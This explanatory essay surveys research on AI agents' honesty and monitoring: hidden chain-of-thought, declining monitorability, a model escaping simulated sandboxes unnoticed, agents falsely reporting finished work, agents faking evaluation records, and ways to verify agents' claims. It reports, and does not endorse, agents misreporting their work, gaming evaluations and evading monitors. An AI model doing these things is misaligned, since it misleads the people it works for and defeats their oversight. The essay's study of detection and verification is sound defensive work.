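Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint swayed an open-weight model. The model mentioned the hint in both its reasoning and its answer in 32.4% of cases, only in its reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have seen no mention of the hint about two-thirds of the time, compared with about an eighth for someone who read the reasoning. However, the researchers found these mentions by searching for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided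 its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports similar omissions in models from several developers. The models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. The paper describes the models' awareness of the hint as "systematically suppressed" in their answers. That may be right, but an answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. An omission can mislead even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything. If an agent marks a branch for deletion because of an instruction in a planted note, and tells the principal only that the branch is old, the principal has no reason to ask about the note.

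Developers have begun using AI monitors to read agents' reasoning, since it reveals more than the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning detects misbehaviour better than watching actions alone, and that leading models can generally, but not perfectly, be monitored this way. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, an account of the same research, warns that changes in training or larger models could weaken the method.

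The ability to monitor AI systems does seem to be weakening. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitoring depends on are declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are declining faster than they expected.

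One test gave models maths problems to solve without writing down any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six. If this ability grows as models improve generally, later models may do more of their reasoning where people can't see it, even if nobody trains them to.

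OpenAI has seen a related change in its own tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's documentation for Astra, in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The tests measure whether models can conceal reasoning when told to, and AISI has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use. A model that solves a problem without written steps isn't necessarily hiding anything, but it leaves the principal with less to check. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that monitors look for ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

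### Why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer

Claude Code's automatic reviewer does not see the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a branch belonged to the agent.

An agent that is overreaching, or that has mistaken a shared branch for its own, will explain itself sincerely, and its explanation can be just as persuasive as a dishonest one.

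Anthropic left command results out of what the reviewer sees, mainly because they may contain planted instructions. The reviewer usually doesn't need them. For example, if planted text leads the agent to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, the command alone shows the problem.

The reviewer became worse at spotting overreach when Anthropic showed it both the agent's messages and the results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. But the comparison added the messages and results together, so it does not show how much harm the agent's messages did on their own, and it included few real cases of overreach. A version given only the commands, without even the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

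Hiding this text can make problems harder to catch. If the agent is about to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. A monitor that sees only actions can also miss a capable agent that is trying to evade it. In another of AISI's tests, researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while such a monitor watched. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it still refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

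This is consistent with the finding that monitors do better when they read a model's reasoning. A monitor searches that reasoning for signs of trouble, whereas the reviewer decides whether the user gave permission, and the agent's opinion is poor evidence of that. Anthropic considers the two checks complementary. A cautious system could let an agent's words count against an action but never in its favour. People could read approval requests the same way, treating "this may delete a colleague's work" as a reason to stop without treating "this is safe" as a reason to go ahead.

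### Reports of work that agents did not do

After the work, the principal may have little evidence of what the agent did except its report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not adequately support it, so some of these claims may have been true. They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success.

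In one case, a user complained that a database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure they existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only then that its code was discarding every database instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code and may not have known that the change didn't work, but it presented an expectation as a result. Dealing with such problems took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

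Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give similar examples. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but not running any tests. Another said it had sent its changes to the server, but the log contained no command to send them. The researchers think the agents may well have believed what they wrote.

The agents in that study also mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions in their reports. Such omissions are unavoidable in a summary, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, when agents had strayed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. The measure was coarse, because it compared only broad types of action, such as reading or writing. But the result suggests that a principal who compares the report with the approved plan could be wrongly reassured by a match.

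Agents also often claim to have finished long, tedious jobs when they have not. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe how they had done it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. The share of incomplete reviews with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

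Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The overall rates of false claims are probably higher than in everyday work, because the researchers designed the tasks to be demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

Other studies have compared agents' claims with the final state of a database, an app or a simulated room. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed simulated customer service and tasks in personal apps, and *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots.

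| Study | Task | Failed or incomplete attempts that agents reported as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviewing files | 52.8% |
| Advani | Airline and retail customer service | 45% and 47% |
| Advani | Telecom customer service | 3% |
| Advani | Personal apps, with older models | 75.8% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Moving objects with a robot | 15.0% to 34.2% |

How far to believe an agent that claims success also depends on how often it succeeds. If an agent succeeds in a share *s* of its tasks and always reports those successes, and also reports success in a share *o* of its failures, then the share of its success claims that are true is

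*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *o*]

Agents' claims of success are less reliable on harder jobs. In Advani's customer-service data, agents succeeded at 82% of tasks (*s*) and claimed success in 36% of their failures (*o*), so about 93% of success claims would be true. In the file reviews, *s* was 32% and *o* was 53%, so a claim to have read everything would be true only 47% of the time.

Some false reports are easy to understand as errors. For example, a robot's agent can misjudge from camera images whether a block is in the right place. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated environments that sometimes reported success after making no progress. Their behaviour is consistent with either misjudging the situation or using the report as a standard way to end the task.

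Errors of perception are less likely to explain the file reviews, since each agent had a record of the files it had opened. Smyth and colleagues make no judgement about intent, but suggest that training may have rewarded agents for appearing to finish. An evaluator who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims a complete review to one that admits a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and never learned the difference between finishing and saying they had finished. OpenAI gave the first explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and began rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

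Prompting an agent to check its own record can reduce false reports. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of three small models to estimate when a report was likely to be false. When the estimated risk was high, the system told the agent to compare its claims with what it had done. This reduced false completion reports by 40.6% on average, so the agents already had the information they needed to correct many of them. That is consistent with error, though a deceitful agent might also back down when told to check.

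The strongest sign of deceit comes from an incident that Smyth and colleagues cite, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, while trying to cheat in an evaluation. The agents expected a scorer to read the record of their actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked entries, which are hard to produce by accident.

A second AI model may not spot a false report either. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded. Given one false claim of success and one true one, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious only 65% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Confident closing words misled the judges. Newer models may do better if they check each claim against the records. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on a measure that combines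 misses and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

A chatbot that promises "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to, because it runs only when the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), Tang, Shen and colleagues gave models 293 requests for things such as reminders, later updates and callbacks. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses. They made a promise they could not keep in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7%.

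OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of cases, as it usually admitted that it could not do what the user wanted. But the same model judged all the responses, including its own, and human reviewers found that it was too quick to call a response a failure. Even after the strictest possible correction for this, Tang and colleagues put the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or more.

These promises are empty regardless of intent, and many probably result from missing information. Developers rarely tell a model whether it will run again after the conversation. When the researchers added a few sentences stating this, the small models' failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. Missing information can't explain the failures that remained.

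Even with a scheduling tool that let them keep promises, the small models failed in 14.8% of responses, and telling them about their limits made no difference. In 7.6% of the cases where keeping a promise required the tool, they promised without using it. Failures fell by 4.4 percentage points when the models were told more firmly to use the tool or admit that they could not help, but they also wrongly refused 8.8 points more of the requests they could have handled. Having the models rewrite only the replies that a checker had flagged worked better, reducing failures by 12.5 points and raising wrongful refusals by 0.8. The rewritten replies were more honest, but the models still had not set the reminder.

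### Checking what remains

The safest way to confirm that an agent has finished is to look at the result. Suppose the team's server holds 58 branches. The principal approves deleting 34 of them by name and tells the agent to leave the payments team's branches alone. The agent replies, "Done. I deleted 34 branches, and 24 remain."

Before the deletion, software saved a list of all 58 names. The new list it retrieves from the server has 24 names, as the agent said, but comparing the names on the two lists shows a discrepancy with the agent's report.

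| | Gone from the server | Still on the server |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved for deletion** | 33 | 1 (fix-login) |
| **Not approved** | 1 (payments-refunds) | 23 |

The agent's count was right, but one approved branch is still there and one of the payments team's branches, payments-refunds, is missing. The remaining branches should be the original set minus those approved for deletion, and any difference needs an explanation. The agent may have deleted payments-refunds by mistake, or a colleague may have removed it during the same few minutes.

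The principal can now ask the payments team about the missing branch. If the saved list also recorded which version of the files each branch pointed to, someone may be able to restore the missing one. After the agent deletes fix-login, the software should list the branches again, because a correction needs confirming as much as the original work did.

The new list has to come from the server, because the copy of the server's branch list saved on a programmer's computer may be out of date. In Git, "git branch -r" shows the saved copy, while "git ls-remote --heads origin" gets the current list from the server. The software should run the second command itself and show the output directly, since an agent that can misreport a deletion can also misreport a list. If the agent can't alter the output, the comparison will expose a false report whether the agent lied or made an honest mistake.

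No study has tested this exact procedure, but Advani's results offer some support. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could independently check the system's state, agents falsely claimed success in 3% of failures, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so independent checking may not account for the whole gap.

The software can check other jobs in similar ways. It can look for a reminder in the scheduler, look for a payment in the bank's record, or run the tests to confirm a claim that they pass. Each check covers only part of what the agent did. The list of branches, for example, would not show that the agent had also copied a password.

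A claim to have read something is harder to check, because reading changes nothing on the server. A log can show which files an agent opened, but not whether it noticed what was in them. Using Smyth and colleagues' method, the principal could plant a known defect in a copy of the files. Agents in that study reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read, and 1.8% of those whose evidence they had not. So an agent that finds the planted defect has almost certainly read that part of the files, though it may have skipped the rest.
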